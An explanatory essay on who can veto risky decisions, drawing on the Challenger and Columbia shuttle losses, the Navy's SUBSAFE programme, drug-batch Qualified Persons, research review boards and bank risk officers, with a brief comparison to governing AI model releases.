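NASA ran the space shuttle and also judged how safe it was to fly, so an engineer who objected to a launch had to persuade other people in the same agency. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and the fourteen astronauts aboard them. Before each loss, engineers had worried about the problem that destroyed the shuttle, but the people with the power to act either never heard their concerns or didn't take them seriously. In 2006 NASA's safety chief and chief engineer both opposed a launch in writing, and the head of the agency listened to them but decided to launch.

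### Challenger, 1986

Four levels of management reviewed each shuttle flight. Contractors, at Level IV, certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's field centres made up Level III, and the programme manager in Houston, Arnold Aldrich, was Level II. At Level I, Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired a final Flight Readiness Review about two weeks before launch. After that, managers were supposed to report any new problem up the same chain.

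Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the joint's design was unacceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. From December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after hot gas had damaged a seal in flight, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, nor Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

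On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared the hardened rubber to a brick being shoved into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference that began at 8.45 pm, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programmes, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

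Managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation. George Hardy, a deputy director, said that he was "appalled" by it, but that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. The evidence was also incomplete. The worst gas leak past the seals had occurred on the coldest flight, but gas had also leaked on a 75°F flight, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger.

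Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

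Because Hardy wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, the company had something close to a veto that night. Thiokol's own managers withdrew the objection under pressure from Marshall, and the Presidential Commission concluded that they did so "in order to accommodate a major customer". The engineers who understood the seals could only advise the executives, who had the power to refuse but also had a contract to protect.

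Lund also explained that he was used to proving to Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. Hardly anyone could have met that standard, since the boosters had survived every earlier flight and had never flown in such cold.

The objection also stopped at Level III. Early in the evening, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had suggested that Reinartz alert Aldrich and bring in Marshall's director, William Lucas. Reinartz told the Presidential Commission that he had decided not to escalate. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone at about 11.30 pm about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level because the launch broke no written criterion and needed no waiver. Lucas heard at 5 am that Thiokol had raised a concern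 and then dropped it. He told no one above him because he was outside the reporting line for launches.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference. Others in the room told him it was not his concern and they would pass on his points as advice. Between about 7 and 9 the next morning, an ice inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster. The team didn't report the reading because no launch criterion covered surface temperatures.

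Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. He said this with hindsight, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. The officials could have learned of the objection only from Reinartz or Mulloy, who had spent the evening arguing against it.

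### Columbia and the case for a technical authority

The commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. The agency opened a safety office at its headquarters in July 1986, but the head of that office had no such authority. Safety staff at the field centres were still funded by the programmes they were checking, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function "with the authority to halt the progress of a critical mission element".

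In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. They treated this strike the same way before engineers had analysed the damage, and refused to authorise pictures of the wing in orbit. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

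An organization can easily give everyone the power to stop work if nobody expects them to use it. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that safety staff had often accepted serious risks without analysis and had said little in the meetings where they were supposed to act as a check.

The 2002 task force had proposed that an independent safety function hold one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. All three would have had to sign off, so any of them could have stopped the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that independent safety staff should be able to shut down launch preparations.

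The board's main proposal, which concerned decisions made long before launch day, was an independent *technical authority* to own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Programme managers have to care about cost and schedule, so the board wanted someone responsible for neither to control the safety margins. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted in FlightGlobal. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times without asking anyone outside the booster project.

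### How the Navy separates approval from management

The board's models included SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it two months after USS Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. During Thresher's last shipyard visit, inspectors had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints, on the understanding that the work would not delay the vessel. Of the joints tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

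SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three offices. The technical authority sets the standards, and its specialists, called *warrant holders*, decide whether to allow any departure from them. The programme manager handles cost, schedule and construction, and must comply with the standards. A safety and quality office audits everyone's work.

Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager gathers the evidence that the submarine meets the requirements. The technical authority and the safety office must approve that evidence before the manager can present it to a certifying official. The official then checks that everyone agrees, and discusses and resolves any dissent. After the trials, a second review decides whether the submarine may operate without restrictions.

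In practice, this is another form of joint sign-off, since the programme manager can't complete the package without the other two offices. The Program Executive Officer for Submarines certifies new submarines, so final approval still comes from someone responsible for building them. The technical authority's power comes from its control over the standards and waivers.

SUBSAFE also covers only whether the submarine stays watertight and can recover from flooding, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow remit leaves SUBSAFE less room to drift into unrelated decisions, as the regulatory staff in Bain's example did when they ruled on brochure colours.

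Sullivan reported that the Navy had lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it had lost only the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had no SUBSAFE certification. That record is impressive, but it can't show how much the division of authority contributed, because submarines changed enormously after 1915 and SUBSAFE also brought in new design rules, inspections and records. Sullivan was also describing a programme whose technical standards he was in charge of.

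The programme also needed continued attention to keep working. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy set up the independent safety office in September 1985, more than twenty years after the programme began.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board reported failure rates of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison has a similar weakness, because the Air Force and commercial customers may have flown different rockets with different budgets.

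### STS-121: two objections and a launch

NASA faced another dispute over foam in 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's mission STS-121. On the first flight after Columbia, a one-pound piece of foam had broken off a wind deflector on the fuel tank. NASA removed the deflectors but kept the *ice/frost ramps*, foam coverings over 37 metal fittings on the tank. The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. In computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and cause catastrophic damage if one hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. A redesigned ramp had failed in the wind tunnel.

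NASA's engineers rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", which made it formally unacceptable. According to Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006), no shuttle had flown with such a rating before. The programme manager, Wayne Hale, decided the risk was too great to accept alone and referred it to the agency's leaders.

A two-day Flight Readiness Review ended on 17 June with a poll of its board. Everyone voted "go" except Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer. A propulsion group from three NASA centres also had doubts, warning that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program", according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006). But the office responsible for the fuel tank supported the flight, and engineers argued on both sides.

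The certificate that senior managers sign before a launch included the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". O'Connor and Scolese crossed them out and wrote their own statements, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. According to Spaceflight Now, Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that he had "no intention to appeal the decision".

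The two men objected to the risk to Discovery, not to its crew. If foam damaged the shuttle beyond repair, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but that the crew could return safely. O'Connor told reporters that he was "not going to lie down in the flame trench or throw my badge down". He thought the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept, but acceptable if the Administrator took responsibility for it.

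The Administrator, Michael Griffin, explained his decision at NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). The shuttle had flown 114 times without losing a vehicle to an ice/frost ramp, and the models predicted more trouble than the flights had shown. He took that mismatch as a sign that NASA didn't fully understand the foam and needed data from more flights. He also thought a hurried redesign might be worse than the old ramps. NASA had to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he feared that caution now would leave it rushing through six flights in the last year.

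The schedule argument is stronger than it may sound, because a wrongful hold in 2006 could have contributed to a wrongful launch in 2010. Griffin pointed out that the safety chief's job was to judge the flight in front of him. Griffin had to consider the later launch as well. He also said that if NASA lost another shuttle, he would move to shut the programme down.

Griffin was less convincing when he said that NASA was not taking a risk with the crew. The shuttle Atlantis could launch a rescue about six or seven weeks after a call for help, and the station had supplies for about 82 days. But Atlantis would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor admitted there would be no time to change them. NASA would have had to fly Atlantis just after learning that the ramps were more dangerous than it had hoped. Russian Soyuz capsules offered another way home, which reduced this problem but did not remove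 it.

Griffin called everything his safety and engineering chiefs told him "advice". If a flight needed everybody's agreement, he said, NASA wouldn't need an Administrator, because "we just make sure that no one is unhappy". This is a fair objection to letting anyone in a crowded review stop a launch, but it doesn't rule out giving one or two named officers a veto on a defined ground. US airlines run thousands of flights a day with dispatchers who have such a veto.

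### What the safe landing proves

Discovery flew in July 2006 and returned safely. Its return is weak evidence that Griffin was right to overrule the two men, because even by his critics' estimate a single flight would probably be safe.

The word "probable" in the risk rating referred to many flights. In one article, Harwood (2006), in *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, took it to mean that a catastrophe was likely at some point in the 17 flights the shuttle had left. Five days later Harwood gave the period as about 100 flights. Suppose that "probable" means an even chance of at least one loss in *n* flights, and that every flight is equally risky. The risk per flight is then

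p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n).

With 17 flights, p is about 4%, and with 100 flights it is about 0.7%. Even at the higher estimate, Discovery had a 96% chance of returning safely. Someone who thought before launch that the 4% estimate and a risk of zero were equally likely should still give the 4% estimate a probability of 49% after the safe landing.

Griffin's 114 earlier flights are much better evidence. If the risk had been 4% each time, the chance of completing them all without a loss would have been about 1%, so he had good reason to reject that figure. At 0.7%, the chance would have been about 45%, so the record is consistent with that estimate. But the earlier flights also had the deflectors that NASA had just removed, although tests and modelling suggested that removing them wouldn't change conditions at the ramps much.

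Anyone at NASA had reason to be wary of arguments from past success. Mulloy had relied on 24 good flights the night before Challenger's launch, and managers before Columbia had relied on two decades of harmless foam loss. Still, given what he knew in June 2006, Griffin had a reasonable case for risking the vehicle. The safe landing didn't settle whether a completed space station was worth perhaps a 0.7% chance of losing a shuttle, because that is a question of values.

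### The right to appeal

O'Connor told reporters that under NASA's 2006 rules, a dissent at a Flight Readiness Review normally required another review at a higher level. An objector no longer depended on a manager like Reinartz to decide that the objection deserved a hearing. According to Harwood, O'Connor voted "no-go" partly so that the decision would go to the highest possible level.

For STS-121, NASA merged the first review and the appeal. Griffin, who would have heard any appeal, attended the review and formally accepted the risk there, the day before the board signed the certificate. He therefore heard the objections from the people making them, before anyone could soften them. In 1986, Moore and Aldrich had not heard the objections to launching Challenger.

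O'Connor and Scolese could have appealed only to the man who had just decided against them, so their choice not to appeal is weak evidence that they were content with the outcome. Their handwritten notes are better evidence of what they thought. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran the review, told the NASA briefing that "no one objects with the decision to go fly". Without the notes, the public might have had only that summary.

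Overruling such a senior objection was not yet routine. Hale remembered at least one earlier "no-go", from a manager responsible for one of the shuttle's systems, but said they had been much less common than at this review. He and the launch director, Mike Leinbach, took the open disagreement as proof that NASA's culture had changed since Columbia. In the past, Hale said, people who didn't understand why a flight was safe would have kept quiet in the meeting and complained in the hall afterwards. Both men had an interest in saying that the culture had changed, and people who object and are overruled may be less willing to speak up the next time.

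## Legal vetoes over medicines and human research

Michael Griffin could launch Discovery over two written objections because NASA's rules let him accept the risk. The head of a drug company can't release a rejected batch of tablets, and a university president can't start a medical study that the responsible ethics board has turned down. The law gives these reviewers a binding veto, so managers who want to go ahead must satisfy the reviewer or find another who will approve.

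### Who can stop a batch of medicine

In the United States, a drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives it "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" finished drugs and their ingredients, containers, packaging and labels. The section has no override clause, so a sales director who objects to a rejection has nobody inside the company to appeal to.

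The unit also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A production manager whose tablets keep failing a test can't relax the limit without the unit's approval, whereas Lawrence Mulloy at NASA waived his own launch constraint six times.

One weakness is that this authority belongs to a department. The section doesn't require a named individual to sign for a batch, and it doesn't regulate who appoints the unit's staff or sets their pay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review*, the unit must review and approve all production and control records, but the people it is checking write many of them. A unit with too few staff, or with a head who hopes to run the factory, could keep its legal authority but rarely use it.

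European Union law gives the veto to an individual, the *Qualified Person* (QP). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a manufacturer can't get a licence without at least one QP, who must certify every batch. A QP needs a university degree, normally of at least four years, in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject. They also need two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or as little as six months after a six-year degree.

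The manufacturer must give the Qualified Person (QP) the means to do the job, and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces the QP unexpectedly. A company that fired its QP the day after a refusal would probably have to explain itself to the regulator, although these rules don't forbid the dismissal. The rules also let a licence holder with the right qualifications act as QP, so the owner of a small firm can certify their own batches even though they would lose the most from a refusal.

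The EU is replacing this directive with Directive 2026/2649, published on 3 December 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). Most of the reform applies only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, and the existing rules continue until then. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) kept the QP and added a duty to audit outlying production sites.

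### A batch with a deviation

Suppose a factory in Ireland makes a batch of paracetamol tablets, and the dryer runs six degrees above its permitted range for twenty minutes. That range is part of the *marketing authorisation*, the regulator's approval of the medicine and of how the company makes it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which sets out how QPs should work, lets a QP certify such a batch in some circumstances.

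Until then the tablets stay at the factory, or travel under quarantine to another approved site. Labels, separate storage or software must keep them out of saleable stock. If the QP is ill and the company has no other, the release is delayed.

Staff test the tablets and check the records, but the QP must personally ensure that the factory's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. The annex lists 21 further checks that the QP may delegate, including supplier audits and test results. It states that the QP "will need to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system". In a busy plant, the QP therefore depends on colleagues for most of the facts and may never hear of a problem that nobody wrote down.

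Here the dryer's log shows the overheating. The QP may consider certifying the batch only if the ingredients, packaging and finished tablets still meet their registered specifications. The factory should investigate thoroughly and correct the cause, perhaps a faulty sensor. A risk assessment should show that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible, and should cover whether to add the batch to the programme that tests how well the tablets keep. If all this satisfies the QP, they sign and date a certificate, and staff can move the tablets into saleable stock.

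If it doesn't, the factory manager can supply more data or write off the batch, but can't sell it. The annex doesn't expressly stop the manager from asking another QP at the same company, but that QP would have to take the overheating into account and sign in their own name.

A QP has more freedom to refuse a batch than to approve one. If the tablets had failed a registered specification, the annex's allowance for deviations would not have applied, even if the failure was trivial and hospitals were running short. The allowance also covers only *unexpected* deviations. If a dryer overheats every week, the deviation is no longer unexpected, and the company may have to ask the regulator to change the marketing authorisation. At least on paper, this prevents companies from accepting recurring faults the way shuttle managers came to treat foam strikes as routine maintenance.

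If a bad batch reaches patients, the register identifies the Qualified Person (QP) who certified it. Manufacturers must keep the entries available to inspectors for at least five years. The QP is responsible for that batch's compliance with the rules, while the company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy.

The directive leaves national authorities to enforce a QP's duties, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They may suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, before anyone has proved a fault. Under the Council of the EU text, a suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a suspended QP presumably couldn't keep working at another factory. Whether a QP also risks a fine or prosecution depends on national law. A QP who refuses a sound batch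 may annoy an employer but is unlikely to face a disciplinary case, so the threat of suspension encourages QPs to hold batches they should release.

### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, a clinical trial of an experimental drug or medical device can't begin until an *institutional review board* has approved it. A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and none may have a conflict of interest in the study. It can approve the study, require changes or reject it.

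Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, officials of a university or hospital may refuse a study that the institutional review board (IRB) has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines and medical devices, applies almost the same wording to the research it regulates. A dean can therefore stop an approved study for being too expensive or embarrassing, but a dean who thinks the board was too timid in rejecting one can only ask it to reconsider or look for a different board.

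A veto doesn't help if the review board fails to use it. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board hadn't ensured that the researchers told participants about them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man who wasn't licensed to practise medicine in the United States. Nobody had overruled the board, but the FDA later found that it had repeatedly broken the rules and had not supervised the trial adequately.

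### The undercover test of 2009

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) described this death to Congress while presenting an undercover investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO tested whether someone with no real expertise or product could get approval to experiment on people.

Its investigators invented a medical device company whose address was a mailbox. They wrote a deliberately vague plan for testing a device meant to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of a "significant risk" device. The investigators also forged a medical licence for their fictitious researcher. They then sent the plan to three real independent boards, which are private and don't belong to the organisation whose research they review.

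Two of the boards asked for so much that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of one of these boards later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The remaining board approved it unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read, but it did not check the FDA's public database before accepting the investigators' claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

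The GAO also set up a fake review board, with only a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) registered the board. It also approved the fake device company's application to become eligible for federal research money, which listed that board as the company's reviewer. HHS had three employees to handle about 300 board registrations and 300 such applications a month, and didn't check whether the information was true. Officials said closer checks wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff.

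The board that approved the plan was Coast IRB, a Colorado company that had also approved trials for major drug companies. It announced in April 2009 that it would close once other boards had taken over its work, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

The GAO tried only three boards and picked ones whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome, so the single approval isn't a reliable guide to how many boards would have passed the plan. But a company with a weak study might choose boards in the same way.

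### Choosing a lenient reviewer

Suppose that each board has a probability *q* of wrongly approving a certain bad study, that the boards err independently, and that the company may try *n* of them. The chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If *q* is 10%, a company that tries three boards has a 27% chance of approval, and one that tries ten has a 65% chance. Even if each board is fairly careful, the company needs only one of them to approve by mistake.

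An airline benefits when its captain and dispatcher make different mistakes, because an unsafe flight leaves only if both approve it. Differences between review boards become a weakness when a company can choose its board, because it may find one that approves a study most would refuse. If every refusal were reported to all the other boards, the company could try only once. In the GAO's test, an employee of one of the boards that hadn't approved the plan later asked, "Did somebody else approve it?", which suggests that the board didn't know where else the plan had been submitted.

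EU manufacturers have fewer reviewers to choose from. Annex 16 allows only a QP of a manufacturer or importer named in the marketing authorisation to certify a batch, so a company can't take a refused batch to just any QP in Europe.

A reviewer can also become lenient without any change in the rules through *capture*, which means coming to serve the interests of the people they are supposed to check. Capture of an adviser may not matter much, since the decision-maker can ask someone else. A captured veto holder is more dangerous, because everybody else takes an official approval as a sign that they can stop worrying. Staff at one of the boards that turned the GAO down said the federal approval number on the fake company's website had made it look credible.

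Independent boards have a motive to please the companies whose studies they judge, because they compete for those companies' business. Coast advertised the speed of its reviews. But the test can't show whether Coast was captured by its clients or merely careless. In a statement quoted by ProPublica, the company blamed its misplaced trust in "the professional credentials of the distinguished men and women" who sat on its board. Haste was already a problem in 1996, when the GAO reported that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review.

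Mergers between review boards may change the incentives. The GAO's later report *Institutional Review Boards* shows the mergers of independent boards that formed the company Advarra. With fewer boards, a company seeking approval for a study has fewer places to try, but if a large board becomes lenient, more studies will be affected.

### Written criteria and new products

One objection to copying these vetoes elsewhere is that they suit decisions with written criteria about items that closely resemble earlier ones. For a batch of paracetamol, the specification says how strong a tablet should be, and the QP may have seen hundreds of earlier batches. A factory that makes 200 batches a year also loses only half a per cent of its output when the QP rejects one, which makes the decision easier for the QP to make and for the manager to accept.

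Research studies fit less well. The boards have written criteria, but one requires risks to be "reasonable in relation to any anticipated benefits", which no laboratory can measure. When the GAO tested three boards by giving them the same plan under the same rules, their verdicts ranged from "probably very safe" to the riskiest plan one member had ever seen.

A new kind of product usually meets neither condition. It has no earlier batches, and often the only people who know enough to write a specification are the ones who want to sell it. Refusal may also cost the company a year's revenue instead of one batch, so the reviewer will face much more pressure. In medicine, regulators, not the QP, decide whether to approve a new drug, and the QP then checks each batch against what they approved. Europa Press reported that the European Medicines Agency's scientific assessment takes 210 days and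 that the reform will cut this to 180.

The first release of a much more capable AI model resembles the approval of a new drug more than the release of a batch. A minor update may be closer to a batch if the company tests it against fixed limits, though an update, unlike a batch, isn't supposed to be identical to the last one. A veto modelled on the QP's would therefore suit minor updates better than the first release of a much more capable model, which is probably the release that matters most.

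The two careful boards in the GAO's test suggest that a narrower veto, based on missing evidence, could work even for something new. They had never seen the device, and they stopped it by asking for documents that an honest applicant would have had. A reviewer can notice that a plan mentions animal tests but omits the results without having a specification or a hundred earlier cases to consult. A risk officer with this veto could stop the Monday launch until the product head ran the missing misuse test, but would still have no agreed standard for judging a bad result.

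## Chief risk officers in banks

A bank makes thousands of small decisions about risk, such as whether to approve a loan or a trade, and a few large ones about how fast to grow and what to reward staff for. The *chief risk officer* (CRO), who heads the second line, may be able to stop some of the small ones, but banking rules give the CRO a right to be heard on the large ones and no veto over them.

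### What the rules let a risk officer block

The main international text is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). According to a BIS summary under the same title, the CRO should have "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board". The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal, so that a chief executive cannot remove a difficult CRO alone.

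The principles don't require banks to give the CRO a veto, but they recommend delaying a new product until the bank can manage the risks properly.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines for banks and supervisors in the EU. Its 2021 guidelines allow, but do not require, a bank to let its head of risk veto decisions made below board level, such as a loan, an investment or a trading limit. A bank that does so should define what the veto covers, how a business unit can appeal, and how the board gets involved. Because the business unit can appeal, the veto works as a hold rather than a final refusal. The head of risk can also challenge the board's own decisions, and the bank should record the grounds, but the board can go ahead. The EBA proposed a revision of the guidelines in August 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under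 CRD VI* (2025).

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, adopted "heightened standards" in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards give the head of risk unrestricted access to the board. They also require the head of risk to tell the chief executive and the board about any significant disagreement with a business unit over a risk, and to tell the board about any such disagreement with the chief executive. An officer who follows these standards can't settle a significant dispute without telling senior leaders, as Stanley Reinartz did at NASA the night before Challenger flew.

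The standards are guidelines, but a bank that ignores them can receive a public enforcement order, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising their threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards*.

Suppose a lending team proposes a $300 million loan to a property developer. A risk officer with a veto over single loans can refuse it. If the board plans to double property lending, however, the officer can only argue against the plan, even though it will lead to many more such loans and probably to bonuses for making them. The officer can hold each loan to the bank's criteria, but the board decides how much risk those criteria allow.

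### HBOS and Credit Suisse

A competitor and the taxpayer rescued HBOS, a large British bank, when it collapsed in 2008. Paul Moore had been its head of group regulatory risk until he lost his job a few years earlier. He later told Parliament that he had warned the board about a sales culture that was out of control, and that the bank had dismissed him for doing so. HBOS denied this, and the accountants it hired to examine his claims supported the bank.

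Moore's warnings were mainly about how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, while its heaviest losses came from lending to companies, especially on property. His case is therefore better evidence of how the bank treated objectors than of what its risk staff foresaw. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the collapse, harshly criticised the whole risk function. Risk staff had lower status than the business divisions, and successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. A formal veto would not have helped much, because an officer in that position had a reason not to refuse the people he hoped to work for. The Basel principle on dismissal might not have helped Moore either, because it protects the CRO and he held a more junior post.

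At Credit Suisse, the risk staff had more power than they used. In March 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, a private investment firm that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few shares, couldn't pay. Credit Suisse had earned about $16 million from this client in the previous year. Its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the firm found that Archegos had gone far over its risk limits for long periods, and that people in both the business and the risk function knew. Early in 2021 the bank asked Archegos for more collateral, but the client kept putting off the conversation and nobody at the bank insisted.

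The limits were written criteria, and the breaches gave risk staff sufficient grounds to escalate or insist on a smaller position. The investigators blamed gaps in the rules less than they blamed people who ignored the warnings and avoided difficult conversations. They also found that the risk function had lost experienced staff, which makes it harder to say that those who remained simply chose not to act.

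In the same month, Credit Suisse froze about $10 billion of funds it had invested through the finance company Greensill. The Swiss regulator later found that the bank had sometimes passed critical questions about Greensill to the company's founder and relied on his answers. A risk officer who gets the facts from the person under suspicion is poorly placed to decide whether to veto a product.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

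Wells Fargo set its branch staff sales goals for accounts, cards and other products. To meet them, thousands of employees broke the rules, for example by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, moving customers' money without permission and falsifying customer details. The bank fired about 5,300 people for such misconduct over five years. Senior managers kept setting goals that put customers at risk, though no single launch decision was at issue.

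Claudia Russ Anderson was group risk officer of the Community Bank, the division that included the branches, from 2004 to 2016. She reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and from autumn 2013 also to Michael Loughlin, the CRO of the whole bank. Russ Anderson belonged to the first line, and from 2012 she managed the team that looked for sales misconduct, so she only partly fits the definition of a risk officer.

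Wells Fargo's structure made it hard for risk staff to oppose a business head. Divisional leaders were told to "run it like you own it", and head-office risk staff deferred to them, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the board's independent directors. The report also describes the divisions' risk managers as "answerable principally to the heads of their businesses", in a passage quoted in American Banker's *Six takeaways from Wells Fargo's report on its sales scandal*.

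Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded that Tolstedt and her group risk officer, Russ Anderson, had impeded escalation and kept the number of firings from the board. They thought the two had probably wanted to deal with the problem in their own way, not to encourage misconduct. The directors had some reason to emphasize what managers had hidden from them, because shareholders were demanding lawsuits over the affair. The directors fired Russ Anderson for cause in February 2017.

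Loughlin doesn't seem to have had much real authority over the Community Bank either. He had suggested several times that the bank send people into branches posing as customers, but wrote in an email that the idea had "never received much support". He testified that Russ Anderson defended the division's business model in most of their dealings.

### The OCC's case against the group risk officer

The OCC charged Russ Anderson in 2020, and an administrative judge held a 38-day hearing. In January 2025, Michael Hsu, then the agency's acting head, ruled against her, fined her $10 million and banned her from banking. She denied the charges and appealed, and a settlement has since replaced his orders. His findings are therefore the agency's view of the evidence, and no court has endorsed them.

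In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Hsu found that a Wells Fargo risk officer had misled the agency's examiners and failed to put effective controls in place, escalate known risks, or offer *credible challenge* to the sales goals. Wells Fargo's policy defined credible challenge as "the communication of an alternative view, opinion, or strategy", based on expertise and professional judgement. This duty required her to argue against a bad plan but did not give her the power to stop it.

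Much of the evidence came from Russ Anderson's own emails and testimony. Before a meeting of the bank's risk management committee in April 2014, a colleague wanted the slides to cover what wasn't working in the bank's sales practices. Russ Anderson replied that she would rather do this verbally, because "this deck is subject to the regulators review". The committee did hear that the division was firing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for misconduct. But she told the committee that the controls were adequate, and didn't mention the pressure on staff or a pause in the monitoring meant to catch offenders.

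The following year, OCC examiners asked how many people the bank had fired over sales misconduct. She mentioned 30, and later another 160. She testified that she hadn't hindered the examiners because the agency already had the figures.

Russ Anderson's main defence to the charge about sales goals was that she couldn't change them. She added that even Tolstedt would have been ignored or replaced for proposing to abolish them. Hsu replied that, even if this was true, Russ Anderson had still done less than her job required, and that if she had no power over the goals, taking the problem to people who did was "her best tool". An OCC examiner had listed changes she could have argued for, including a formal policy against firing people who missed their goals, and no sales credit for doubtful accounts.

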